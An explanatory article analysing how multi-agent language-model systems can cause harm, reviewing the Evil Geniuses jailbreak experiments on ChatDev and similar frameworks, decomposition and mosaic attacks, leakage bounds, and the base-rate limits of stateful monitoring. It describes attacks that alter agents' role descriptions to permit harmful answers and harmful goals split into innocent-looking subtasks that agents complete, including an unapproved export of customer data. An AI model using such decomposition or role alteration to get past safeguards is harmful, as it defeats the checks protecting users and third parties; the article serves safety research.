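# How systems of several language-model agents can cause harm by splitting tasks

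## What a multi-agent system is and what the domino effect means

A multi-agent system is a group of two or more AI agents that pass work or messages to one another. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as files, a web browser, a code interpreter or a messaging account, to pursue a goal. Developers build these systems because some jobs are too long or too varied for one agent. Dividing the work also creates two safety problems. First, a person or the system itself can split a harmful goal into steps that each look innocent, so that none of the agents carrying out the steps sees the whole goal. Second, when one agent makes a mistake or goes along with something it should have refused, the agents that rely on its work can spread the fault. The phrase "domino effect" fits either problem, so it needs a careful definition, because the two have different causes and remedies.

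### Agents, orchestrators and subtasks

Anthropic's engineering article *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each turn, the model reads everything in its context (its instructions, the task and a record of what it has done so far) and writes out an action, such as a web search. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) puts this in symbols. If hₜ is the agent's history at step t and π is its decision rule, the agent picks an action aₜ = π(hₜ), the environment returns an observation oₜ, and the next history hₜ₊₁ is the old one with aₜ and oₜ appended. The starting history h₀ contains the task as the agent received it. Apart from what training has put into π, the choice of action depends only on that agent's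 own history, so an agent that receives a fragment of a task has only that fragment to judge by.

Kim and colleagues call a system multi-agent if it contains more than one such loop, so a model that reviews its own draft is still a single agent.

An orchestrator is the agent that plans a task, divides it into subtasks and hands them to other agents, called subagents. Dividing the task is called decomposition. In a harmless example from Anthropic, a user asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched one company after another and failed to find the answer, while an orchestrator split the work among several subagents and got it right. For each subtask, the orchestrator has to specify an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the job. When it gave less detailed instructions, about as short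 as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Even instructions that cover all four items leave out why the user wants the answer.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives a few practical reasons for dividing work among agents. Models answer less well when irrelevant material fills their context. A customer-support agent diagnosing a fault doesn't need 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of order history, so a second agent can read the history and pass on the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Several agents searching at once also cover more material than one, and an agent with a handful of tools picks the right one more reliably than an agent with forty. These benefits come largely from showing each subagent only part of the job, so a developer who shows subagents more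 of it loses some of the benefit.

As models have improved, it has become less clear that multi-agent systems are worth their extra cost. Anthropic says they usually use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent. Its own research system, built on the Claude 4 models of 2025, beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), from the benchmarking company Vals AI, found less benefit. It had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each build 50 web applications, alone and as teams, at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant gain. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) now advises companies to merge many of their subagents back into one agent and keep subagents for cases such as verification and parallel work. OpenAI and Anthropic still ship a lead agent with subagents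 as a built-in feature, so the arrangement is common even where it isn't needed.

### What refusal training has to go on

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, and by rewarding the answers that human raters, or other models applying written rules, judge to be better. After this training, the model tends to decline when the text in its context resembles what it learned to decline. Many deployments add a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or outputs.

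Researchers measure two rates. The refusal rate is the share of harmful tasks that a model or system declines, and the harmful completion rate is the share that it carries out in full. The two may not add up to 100%, because an agent can start a harmful task and then fail or stop partway. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) recorded refusals at the planning stage separately from refusals by agents that had already received a subtask. They left all safety instructions out of the agents' prompts, so every refusal came from the models' training.

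Training of this kind gives an agent a per-step check, in which it judges each request it receives. What the agent can see depends on the topology, meaning who can send messages to whom. In a star, all messages pass through one central agent, usually the orchestrator, which sees the whole request while the others see only what it sends them. In a chain, the agents work in a fixed order and each sees what the previous agent passed on. In a mesh, any agent can write to any other, and in the mesh that Hagag and colleagues tested, each could see the overall goal.

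Specialists in a star can be strictly isolated. In the same experiments, each call to a specialist opened a fresh context, and the only outside message in it was the text the orchestrator had just written. The specialist received the original request, the orchestrator's reasoning or the other specialists' output only if the orchestrator pasted them in. Developers can loosen this isolation by giving all agents a shared memory or a common store of files, so the topology alone does not determine what information an agent has.

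Information can also get lost when no agent is hiding it. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that when findings have to pass through an orchestrator, critical details are often lost after several handoffs. Kim and colleagues treat this loss as inherent, since agents have to compress what they know into messages. A summary can leave out a sentence such as "do not share this outside the company."

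### Live figures for the board

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee who asks a company's AI system to feed the quarter's customer account data continuously to an online dashboard, so that the board can view live figures on personal devices before a meeting. The orchestrator splits the request into three subtasks for different agents. One extracts the records from the company's business software, another reformats them for the dashboard, and a third publishes them to an outside workspace and sets them to refresh. Together, these routine steps put customers' personal data outside the company without the data-protection approval that its policy requires.

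The policy forbids sending personal data to an external destination without approval. The extracting agent handles the data but may have no information about the destination. The publishing agent is given the destination and can find the customers' details if it looks inside the table, so the concealment is imperfect. The orchestrator has both facts in its context, but it will stop only if it also has the policy and compares its plan with it. A per-step check can pass all three subtasks. A whole-plan check, which judges the subtasks together before any of them runs, can take the combination into account, and Ahad and colleagues propose a verifier of this type. Their agents were models prompted to play these roles, so a model planned the leak in a simulation and no real company lost data.

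### Three meanings of "domino effect"

The term "domino effect" comes from *Evil Geniuses* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2023), where it means a chain reaction in which one agent abandons its safety limits and leads the others to abandon theirs, partly by breaking harmful actions into milder-looking subtasks that the others take up. This definition combines two mechanisms, and the image of falling dominoes suggests a third, in which one agent passes an ordinary mistake to the next.

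A harmful task split into innocent-looking parts can be completed without any agent misbehaving. In the board example, all three agents respond to their instructions as well-behaved agents would, and the harm comes from their combined work. "Decomposition" describes this better than "domino effect", since no agent's misbehavior triggers another's. The evidence comes mainly from controlled comparisons, in which researchers give the same harmful tasks to a single agent and to a multi-agent system built from the same model, then compare how often each completes them. Hagag and colleagues did this in a browser, on a desktop and in a coding environment. If the system is a star with isolated specialists, a higher completion rate is fairly good evidence that the splitting itself causes the increase. In a mesh, the agents also influence one another, which could cause the same increase. Mathematical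 arguments are useful too, because whether permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result is partly a question of logic.

In the strict sense, the domino effect occurs when one agent's lapse draws in others. Suppose the extracting agent reads a note that the export has no approval, goes ahead anyway, and tells the publishing agent that the matter is settled. The publishing agent, which might have objected on its own, goes along. In this case the extracting agent had good reason to stop, and a per-step check on it could have caught the lapse. Researchers study the effect by steering one agent towards a harmful goal and watching whether the others follow, or by letting agents discuss a harmful request and seeing what they conclude. Such experiments need a control in which the other agents face the same request without another agent's example, to show whether they would have complied anyway.

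An error cascade is the spread of a mistake through agents that reuse each other's output, and it needs neither an attacker nor a harmful request. The extracting agent might accidentally pull last year's figures and label them as current. The reformatting agent then accepts the label, the publishing agent accepts the table, and the board bases its decision on the wrong numbers. Refusal training doesn't help because there is nothing to refuse, but checking the figures would. Researchers study cascades by following an error from agent to agent, or by running the same tasks with the same tools and computing budget under different topologies, as Kim and colleagues did. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) adds a mathematical model of spread, fitted to the share of a system an error had reached over time in star, chain and mesh topologies. A close fit supports the model as a description of the overall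 pace of spread, but doesn't explain why a particular agent accepted the error.

Agents can also make the same mistake independently, which looks much like a cascade from outside. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a writing exercise in which several agents, in several separate runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. Agents in different runs couldn't copy each other, but they shared a model and therefore its tendencies. Several agents holding the same wrong belief is therefore weak evidence that the belief spread between them, unless somebody has traced their messages.

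### Who splits the task

Decomposition itself comes in different forms depending on who does it, and the difference decides where the full goal is visible.

A user can split a task beforehand and send each part to a different model, or to the same model in separate conversations. There is no orchestrator, and no agent receives the overall goal. If all the requests go to one provider, it has a record of every part and could in principle connect them through stateful monitoring, which judges a request together with earlier ones. If the requests go to several providers, only the user has all the parts. Evidence about this kind of misuse comes from experiments in which researchers act as the user, and from providers' reports of misuse they have caught.

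An orchestrator can also split a task for someone who has openly asked for something harmful, as in the experiment by Hagag and colleagues. The orchestrator reads the whole goal, so it can refuse at the planning stage, and an experiment can measure how often it does. If it plans instead, the agents below it receive narrow instructions without the context that would have made the purpose obvious.

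Misuse is hardest to police when nobody intends it. An assistant who simply wants the directors to have their figures could send the board request in good faith, and a filter for malicious wording would find nothing. Ahad and colleagues model the requester as an insider with ordinary access who only sends one request. An honest colleague might use the same words, and the orchestrator would plan from the same text, so their experiment bears on the mechanism of accidents as well as attacks. It is a poor guide to how often either happens, because they had a model write requests aimed at producing plans that break a policy, and ordinary office requests have no such aim. Estimating a rate would require records from deployed systems, though a log of requests and tool calls does not record what the requester had in mind.

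## The 2023 experiment that named the domino effect

The term "domino effect" dates from November 2023, when Tian and colleagues tested groups of agents with altered instructions that could make a single model answer harmful questions. They concluded that groups were easier to subvert than single models, partly because one agent's failure set off failures in others. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the rates they measured are out of date. Their explanation still matters, but their tables support it less firmly than their conclusions suggest.

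### Three frameworks and 72 questions

Tian and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, each of which gives copies of a model different roles. *CAMEL*, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out, after a third agent has rewritten the human's idea as a more specific task. *MetaGPT*, by Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), simulates a software company whose five roles, from product manager to quality engineer, work in a fixed order. ChatDev, which Qian, Cong and colleagues presented in *Communicative Agents for Software Development* (2023), also simulates a software company, with seven roles: chief executive, product chief, technology chief, programmer, reviewer, tester and art designer. A ChatDev project goes through design, coding, testing and documentation, mostly in chats between two agents, one instructing and the other answering.

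An agent in these frameworks starts with a role description that sets out who it is, what organization it works for and how it should behave. Tian and colleagues attacked the agents by altering these descriptions to permit harmful answers. In some runs they altered the description of the whole organization, which applies to every agent, and in others the description of a single role. They wrote the alterations by hand when comparing frameworks, and had a separate team of agents generate them for the other tests.

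The researchers started with questions from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests released with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They found many near-duplicates, so they filtered the questions, wrote new ones and added two subjects: attacks on machine-learning models and rebellion by AI systems. Their appendix lists twelve categories with 5 to 10 questions each, 72 in all. The percentages for this set are consistent with that total. For example, 15.28% is 11 out of 72.

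They scored the answers on three measures. Non-refusal means the reply contained no explicit refusal, so an evasive or useless reply counts. Partial harm means the reply gave some details of the harmful behavior, and full harm means it gave complete details. Full harm is the closest to a harmful completion rate. AdvBench's creators had used a slightly stricter standard than non-refusal, counting a success only when the model made "a reasonable attempt" at the behavior. Scoring of this kind later drew criticism, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) offered better questions and a more accurate automatic grader.

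### From one agent to seven

The main comparison used the hand-written alterations on single models and on all three frameworks.

| System | Model | Agents | Non-refusal | Partial harm | Full harm | Fully harmful answers (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 88.9% | 41.7% | 15.3% | 11 |
| CAMEL | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 94.4% | 34.7% | 29.2% | 21 |
| MetaGPT | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 98.6% | 47.2% | 31.9% | 23 |
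| ChatDev | GPT-3.5 | 7 | 98.6% | 51.4% | 40.3% | 29 |
| Single model | GPT-4 | 1 | 61.1% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15 |
| ChatDev | GPT-4 | 7 | 87.5% | 43.1% | 38.9% | 28 |

The table is good evidence that ChatDev gave complete harmful answers to more questions than a single model did, but weak evidence that seven agents are worse than two. Full harm rises with every increase in the number of agents, but only two questions separate CAMEL from MetaGPT. Eight separate CAMEL from ChatDev, and in a simple test of two proportions, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six (p ≈ 0.16). The gap of 18 between GPT-3.5 alone and ChatDev would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Partial harm doesn't follow the same pattern, since it fell from 30 questions with the single model to 25 with CAMEL.

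If agents were leading each other to refuse less, ChatDev should have refused fewer questions than the single model. With GPT-3.5 there was little room for this, because the single model refused only 8 of the 72 questions. The main change was that the answers became more complete. GPT-3.5 alone gave complete details in 11 of the 64 answers it didn't refuse (17%), and ChatDev did so in 29 of 71 (41%). At the single model's rate, ChatDev's seven extra non-refusals would have added about one fully harmful answer instead of 18. A group that drafts, reviews and tests its work can be expected to produce fuller answers to any question, harmful or not.

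GPT-4 is a better test because it refused 28 questions on its own. ChatDev running on GPT-4 refused only 9, and by the same calculation those extra non-refusals account for about half of the rise in full harm. But the drop in refusals may reflect a content filter rather than the agents' willingness to answer. Tian and colleagues note that a filter blocked most of the answers lost with GPT-4, replacing the text with a notice. They suggest that ChatDev got past this filter by putting the material into programs and documents. If the filter caught less in code files than in prose, the non-refusal rate would rise without any agent influencing another.

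The frameworks also differ in much more than the number of agents. MetaGPT's agents exchange structured documents through a shared pool instead of chatting. CAMEL's standard description includes a sentence telling the answering agent to decline instructions on moral or legal grounds, so unless the alteration removed it, CAMEL's agents had a safety instruction working against the attack. ChatDev gives a model far more chances to add detail. Qian and colleagues counted an average of 46 messages and about 17 files per project in ordinary use. Tian and colleagues stopped a conversation as a failure if the attack hadn't worked within five steps (they entered it in their step counts as ten), but using the same limit doesn't make a chat with one model comparable to a run of ChatDev's simulated company. They mention the greater number of conversations as one reason why groups were more vulnerable.

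One could isolate the effect of the number of agents by running ChatDev with two, five and seven roles, or by having one agent go through ChatDev's whole sequence alone. Later comparisons, such as the one by Hagag and colleagues, hold more of the other factors constant.

The comparison has a more basic flaw as a test of the domino effect in particular. The experiment changed the description of the whole system, so every agent began with permission to give harmful answers and none needed to get it from another.

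### Whose dialogue the ablation tested

Tian and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, on the team of agents that carried out the attack. In that team, a writer drafted the altered role description, a reviewer judged whether it still worked as a role description, and a tester tried it on the target. When the target refused, the writer started again. Tian and colleagues removed the reviewer, the tester or both, and measured how often the target didn't refuse. They reported that success fell sharply without "collaborative dialogue among agents", referring to the agents on the attacking team.

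| Attacking team | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer alone | 52.9% | 37.5% | 40.3% |
| Writer and reviewer | 54.2% | 44.4% | 47.2% |
| Writer and tester | 93.1% | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| All three | 97.5% | 68.1% | 93.1% |

On GPT-3.5, adding the reviewer to the writer made almost no difference, while adding the tester gained 40 percentage points. The gain probably didn't come from conversation itself, or the reviewer would have helped too. The tester checked whether a draft worked and, if it didn't, triggered another attempt. A simple program with a retry loop could do much of that without dialogue.

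Retrying alone can account for a large gain. If each draft works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k drafts works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 52.9%, at least one of five drafts would work 97.7% of the time, very close to what the full team achieved on GPT-3.5. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 90.5%, well above the actual 68.1%, so repeated drafts probably kept failing on some questions. Tian and colleagues also report that when the team altered single roles and tried the results on a lone model, success rose from 39.6% to 97.5% over repeated rounds.

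Another problem with the GPT-3.5 column is that its four figures come from two sets of questions. The exact figures for the writer alone and the full team, 52.88% and 97.50%, match 275 and 507 successes out of 520, the number of prompts in the full AdvBench according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). No whole number out of 72 gives either percentage. The two middle figures fit 72 questions but not 520. The apparent gain of 1.3 points from the reviewer therefore compares different tests and doesn't show whether the reviewer helped. The two middle rows can be compared with each other, and the team with a tester succeeded on 67 questions while the team with a reviewer succeeded on 39.

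All four ChatDev figures are consistent with a set of 72 questions, and the reviewer made more difference in that column. It added 5 questions to the writer's 29, and 12 to the 55 that the writer and tester managed together. The tester still added more in both cases, 26 and 33. Tian and colleagues think the reviewer made the altered description fit better into the wider system. This is plausible, since a role that has to work alongside six others can fail in ways that don't arise with a single model. But the finding is about how to prepare an attack. The ablation couldn't show whether ChatDev's own agents influenced one another, because ChatDev's team stayed the same throughout.

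### Rank and order inside ChatDev

Tian and colleagues came closer to testing the domino effect in the experiments where they altered only one ChatDev role.

| Altered role or stage | Non-refusal | Partial harm | Full harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product chief | 80.6% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| Chief executive | 75.0% | 29.2% | 16.7% |
| Technology chief | 68.1% | 26.4% | 18.1% |
| Programmer | 6.9% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
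| Reviewer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Design stage | 90.3% | 48.6% | 34.7% |
| Coding stage | 73.6% | 37.5% | 23.6% |
| Testing stage | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Documentation stage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper offers two explanations. The first is that senior agents direct junior ones, so a harmful instruction from the top reaches every agent below. The paper describes an agent's influence as directly proportional to its rank. The second is that ChatDev works in sequence, so if an agent refuses at an early stage, the project ends before the later stages begin.

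In ChatDev, the effects of an agent's rank and its place in the sequence are hard to separate, because the senior agents also go first. The chief executive asks the product chief what form the product should take, then asks the technology chief for a programming language. The technology chief tells the programmer what to write, and the reviewer and tester join once there is code to examine. Altering the product chief had more effect than altering the chief executive, which doesn't match their ranks, but the difference was only four questions. The documentation stage provides better evidence. According to Qian and colleagues, the three chiefs write the documents with the programmer, so the most senior agents take part in the last stage. Altering that stage had no effect, which suggests that sequence matters more than rank.

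The order in which the agents act also affects how to interpret the 0% scores. If the earlier agents had already refused, the altered reviewer never got to act, so its 0% score doesn't show how it would have behaved.

The stage results are better evidence of influence between agents than the comparison of frameworks is. When only the testing stage was altered, the company refused all 72 questions, so the ordinary design and coding agents must have stopped them all. When only the coding stage was altered, 53 questions got through, so the ordinary design agents must have let at least those pass. This is plausible because the design agents mostly settle innocuous matters such as the programming language. The ordinary coding agents must therefore have stopped those 53 questions when only testing was altered. But when only the design stage was altered, 65 questions got past the same coding agents.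 At least 46 questions must belong to both groups (53 + 65 − 72), and the coding agents refused these after an ordinary design stage but complied after an altered one.

This inference holds only if the scores describe the whole project, not just the replies of the altered stage, and if repeated runs give similar results. It also doesn't explain why the coding agents complied. They may have followed the design agents' example, which would be the domino effect in the strict sense. Or the design agents may have passed on a specification that no longer looked harmful, in which case the cause was decomposition.

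### One example and no count

Tian and colleagues present the chain reaction, which they more often call a "butterfly effect", through one illustrated example from the design stage. They use it to describe both mechanisms behind the chain reaction, imitation and decomposition. They don't report how many projects contained such a chain, how many agents it reached or which mechanism was involved.

The paper's tables allow a rough check on the strength of the domino effect. If one corrupted agent reliably corrupted the rest, altering a single senior role should do nearly as much damage as altering the description that all the agents share. Altering the product chief came fairly close on non-refusals, with 58 questions against 71 for the shared description. The gap was wider for fully harmful answers. Altering one of the three chiefs produced 12 to 15 of them, compared with 29 for the shared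 description and 11 for GPT-3.5 working alone. One altered agent could apparently keep a project from ending in a refusal much more easily than it could get the whole company to complete the harmful work. The figure of 29 is uncertain, because the paper gives identical results on all three measures for the hand-written and the generated alterations of the shared description, so one set of runs may appear under both headings.

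To properly count the agents affected by the domino effect, researchers would use the transcripts to find the first agent in each project that complied with the harmful request. They would then count only the later agents that complied in the group but refused when tested alone. Many might comply in both settings. *TAMAS* (2025), a later benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, found low refusal rates even for openly malicious instructions, and some agents carried out requests they had recognized as possibly malicious. Later experiments on group discussion come closer to this test because they compare agents' answers alone with their answers after hearing from others.

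## Theory of why harmless steps can add up to harm

When a task is split up, steps that a safeguard is right to allow individually can together produce a result that it should prevent. This doesn't depend on any particular model, and the proof needs only three elements. It is harder to work out how much the separate steps reveal about the whole task, and how many ordinary users a safeguard would obstruct by acting on that evidence.

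### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a decomposition attack as a set of requests that can together accomplish a harmful goal that none of them can accomplish alone. Under this definition, even a flawless check that judges each request separately passes all of them.

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) uses a simple model of capabilities to prove that such cases exist. A capability is anything a system can do or obtain, and a rule lists the capabilities that jointly unlock another one. If the only rule is that two ordinary capabilities, u₁ and u₂, together unlock a forbidden one, f, then an agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't reach f, but two agents with one each can reach it by pooling what they have. In the board example, u₁ would be access to the customer records, u₂ the ability to publish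 to an outside workspace, and f the exposure of personal data. The proof depends on a rule that requires more than one capability. If every rule required only one, then anything two agents could reach jointly, one of them could already reach alone, and checking the agents separately would be enough.

Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe. Each forbidden result therefore has a list of minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe combinations that become safe if any one member is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain one of these sets. The full list can be enormous, but checking one group is quick because a program only has to apply the rules until they yield nothing new. (Spera claims that recognizing a minimal unsafe set is computationally hard. This appears to be a mistake, because one can remove each member in turn and rerun the quick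 check.) The theorem shows only that a plan can be unsafe even when every part passes its check. It is not an argument against checking whole plans, since that is quick.

The quick check requires somebody to have written down the rules and the forbidden results, which is the hard part in practice. In Spera's model, adding a capability to an unsafe set also never makes it safe. Data-protection approval would make the board's export legitimate, so a modeler would have to treat the lack of approval as a separate ingredient. Spera concedes that the phenomenon has long been known in logic and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. Spera works for a company and has filed for a patent on the method, which is a reason for caution about its practical value, though anyone can check the three-element proof.

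Sometimes the harmful part of a task is outside the AI system. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, gives the example of a phishing email. The text may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the attachment or the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails, including honest marketing. The essay lists exceptions, including sexual material involving children, which is harmful however it is used, so a model can recognize and refuse the request without further context.

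### Measuring what permitted answers give away

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) described an early version of the problem, which they called "mosaic prompts". They represent a forbidden text as a structure S applied to permitted pieces e₁ to eₙ. A user collects the pieces in separate conversations and then assembles them. Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a similar idea in fiction, in which several robots together poison a person through actions that each seem innocent.

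The argument proves very little when taken to its extreme. Every text consists of letters, and any useful model must be allowed to output letters. But a user who knows which letters to put in which order already knows the text, so the model provides no new information. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the practical risk depends on what the user already knows. A useful measure of harm therefore has to compare the user's knowledge before and after using the model.

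*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains how harmless steps can add up to harm by distinguishing two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make a model produce a particular forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question and can infer it from permitted replies, so success is a matter of degree.

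Let q be the forbidden question and h the record of the attacker's other questions and the model's replies. Let b₀ be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer to q before the exchange, and b₁ the probability after reading h. The leakage is

b₁ × ln(b₁ / b₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the attacker's belief in the right answer goes from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. If it goes from 0.1% to 0.9%, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker is still almost certainly wrong. An attacker who knew the answer all along gains nothing, and the leakage is zero.

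An open-ended question can have many forbidden answers. Glukhov and colleagues collect these in a set A and add up the leakage over its members. Because a model's replies vary, they average this sum over the replies it might give to get the expected leakage. A safeguard meets their standard for k questions at level ε if the expected leakage is at most ε for every choice of k questions and every set of starting beliefs considered.

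A provider that can't connect a user's conversations can only limit each reply separately. Suppose it keeps every single reply to a leakage of at most ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total L over k replies then satisfies

L ≤ kε + d₂ + d₃ + … + dₖ

where dⱼ measures how strongly the jth reply depends on the earlier ones once the answer to the forbidden question is fixed. If there is no such dependence, the d terms vanish and the leaks at most add up, so six replies limited to 0.02 each give away no more than 0.12. To hold a total limit over 100 questions, the provider would have to hold each reply to a hundredth of it.

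The d terms can be much larger than kε. Suppose one reply contains a random number, and another contains the combination of a safe with that number added digit by digit, without carrying. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the combination, so ε is zero, but anyone with both can recover it by subtracting, so the entire leak is in d₂. This is the information-theoretic counterpart of Spera's u₁ and u₂. Models have little reason to answer this way, but the example shows that small individual leaks do not guarantee a small total.

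The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't show how close a real attacker would come to it. It also treats the k questions as fixed in advance, but the attacking model in the accompanying experiments wrote a second batch of questions after reading the first replies. Finally, the proof assumes that the attacker's beliefs follow the rules of probability, but the beliefs of people and language models do so only roughly.

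In those experiments, small attacking models tried to answer multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark that stands in for hazardous knowledge. They could ask a larger, filtered model at most six questions. On average, they gained more by splitting the benchmark question than by trying to get a direct answer, and they set off the filters less often. The multiple-choice format helped them because they only had to pick the correct answer from the options.

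### The cost to honest users

Glukhov and colleagues also construct a safeguard that meets a limit on each reply, but meeting it can make the model much less useful. The safeguard passes on the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty text. If the most revealing reply would leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, t has to be 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, so on average nine replies in ten are blank. If blank replies are useless, the model's average usefulness also falls to a tenth. The number of questions k matters so much because an attacker can repeat the question, and ten tries have a 65% chance of producing at least one real reply. The most revealing question anyone could ask determines t, so a cook asking for a recipe gets blank replies as often as a would-be poisoner, unless the provider can tell in advance which questions need the safeguard.

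A more general theorem limits the usefulness of any safeguard that meets the standard for single replies. Let U be the information that an honest user gains from a reply. Then

U ≤ ε + the smallest value of (H + G)

For a given forbidden question, H is the uncertainty that someone who already knew the forbidden answer would still have about the honest user's own question. G is the information the reply gives about permissible answers to the forbidden question. The minimum is over all forbidden questions and all the attackers' starting beliefs.

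A bank employee who trains colleagues to spot fraud may want to know how swindlers win people's trust, which a swindler also wants to know. The answer to the swindler's question would also answer the trainer's, so H is close to zero, and the trainer can learn little more than ε unless G is large. A gardener's question about tomato blight has almost nothing in common with any forbidden question, so H is large and the theorem barely restricts the reply. The theorem therefore allows for safeguards much less wasteful than random blanks, though Glukhov and colleagues don't construct one. They suggest that unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, could become such a safeguard if researchers found a way to attach guarantees to it.

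### One malicious user in 10,000

A provider that can see all of a user's requests can also use stateful monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor favor this approach in their essay because hundreds of requests from one account offer far more evidence than any single request. How much more depends on how rare malicious users are.

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious, and that a malicious user is three times as likely as an ordinary one to send each of five requests. The odds of malice start at 1 to 9,999. By Bayes' theorem, one request triples them to 3 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.03%. If the requests are independent evidence, all five multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, and the probability rises to 243 / 10,242, or about 2.4%.

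Suppose 100 of a million users are malicious and send all five requests, while each ordinary user sends each request independently with probability 1/3. About 4,115 ordinary users (999,900 / 243) will then send all five by chance. If a safeguard flags everyone who sends the full set, a reviewer would have to clear about 41 innocent people for every malicious one. Judging by a single request would be much worse, because it would flag 333,300 ordinary users.

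The 2.4% depends only on the ratio of three, but the number of people flagged depends on how common the requests are. If malicious users sent each request with probability 0.3 and ordinary users with probability 0.1, about ten ordinary users in the million would send the full set, and usually no malicious user would. The safeguard would raise hardly any false alarms, but it would miss nearly all the malicious users.

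Multiplying by three each time is valid only if the requests are independent within each group, meaning that among malicious users, and separately among ordinary ones, sending one request doesn't make the others more or less likely. Real requests often break this assumption. A student on a security course might send all five in one afternoon because they belong to the same assignment. Sending one request can also make the others less likely, if each has an innocent use but hardly anyone has all five uses at once. The table keeps the 100 malicious users, who all send the full set, and changes only the behavior of the ordinary ones.

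| Behavior of ordinary users | Ordinary users flagged | Share of flagged users who are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Each request is independent, with probability 1/3 | about 4,115 | 2.4% |
| A third send all five, the rest send none | 333,300 | 0.03% |
| Only 100 people have a reason to send all five | 100 | 50% |

In the second row, the last four requests add no evidence beyond the first. In the third row, the requests are much more suspicious together than separately, which is what designers of stateful monitoring hope for. Telling which row applies requires data on what ordinary users ask for in combination, because the wording of the requests is not enough.

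Computer security has faced this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small network that logs a million events a day, 20 of which belong to break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine. Axelsson expected the person in charge would soon learn to ignore them.

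Tests of safeguards can hide the difficulty because researchers usually include many harmful cases. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid scores that shift with the share of harmful cases, and report how many attacks a monitor catches while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of harmless records. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but a 10% false alarm rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms in a service with a million users and one record each.

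The base rate matters less when the plan itself is harmful. In the board example, the export breaks the company's policy whether or not the employee is malicious, so a check of the whole plan doesn't depend on inferring a rare motive from requests that many people send. The check can still get a plan wrong.

### Whether better models raise the risk

A more capable model gives better answers to innocent questions, which might make those answers more useful to someone combining them to cause harm. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem relevant to this idea, though it is easy to overinterpret.

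They imagine an attacker who asks k permitted questions in separate sessions and hands the replies to a composer, which may be a person or another model, to assemble. The deployed composed risk, D, is the probability that the assembled result falls into a forbidden set F. To define a comparison, Liao and colleagues introduce an ideal model that reproduces the distribution of answers implicit in the training data. The reference composed risk, T, is the probability of a forbidden result when the same composer works from the ideal model's replies. The excess loss Δᵢ measures how much worse the real model predicts the ideal answers to the ith question than the ideal model does. The theorem is

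|D − T| ≤ √(½ × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ))

The proof starts with excess loss, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Because the sessions are independent, the divergences for the k replies add up. Running the replies through a composer can't increase the total, since processing never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the two distributions' probabilities for any event, including a forbidden result, differ by at most the square root of half the total divergence.

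For five questions with an excess loss of 0.01 each, the sum is 0.05 and the two risks differ by at most √0.025, or about 0.16. With an excess loss of 0.1 each, the limit is √0.25, or 0.5. Once the sum reaches 2, the limit is 1 and the theorem adds no information, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The sum can easily get this large because each loss is for a whole answer. An excess loss of 0.01 per token adds up to 1 over a 100-token answer, and to 5 over five such answers.

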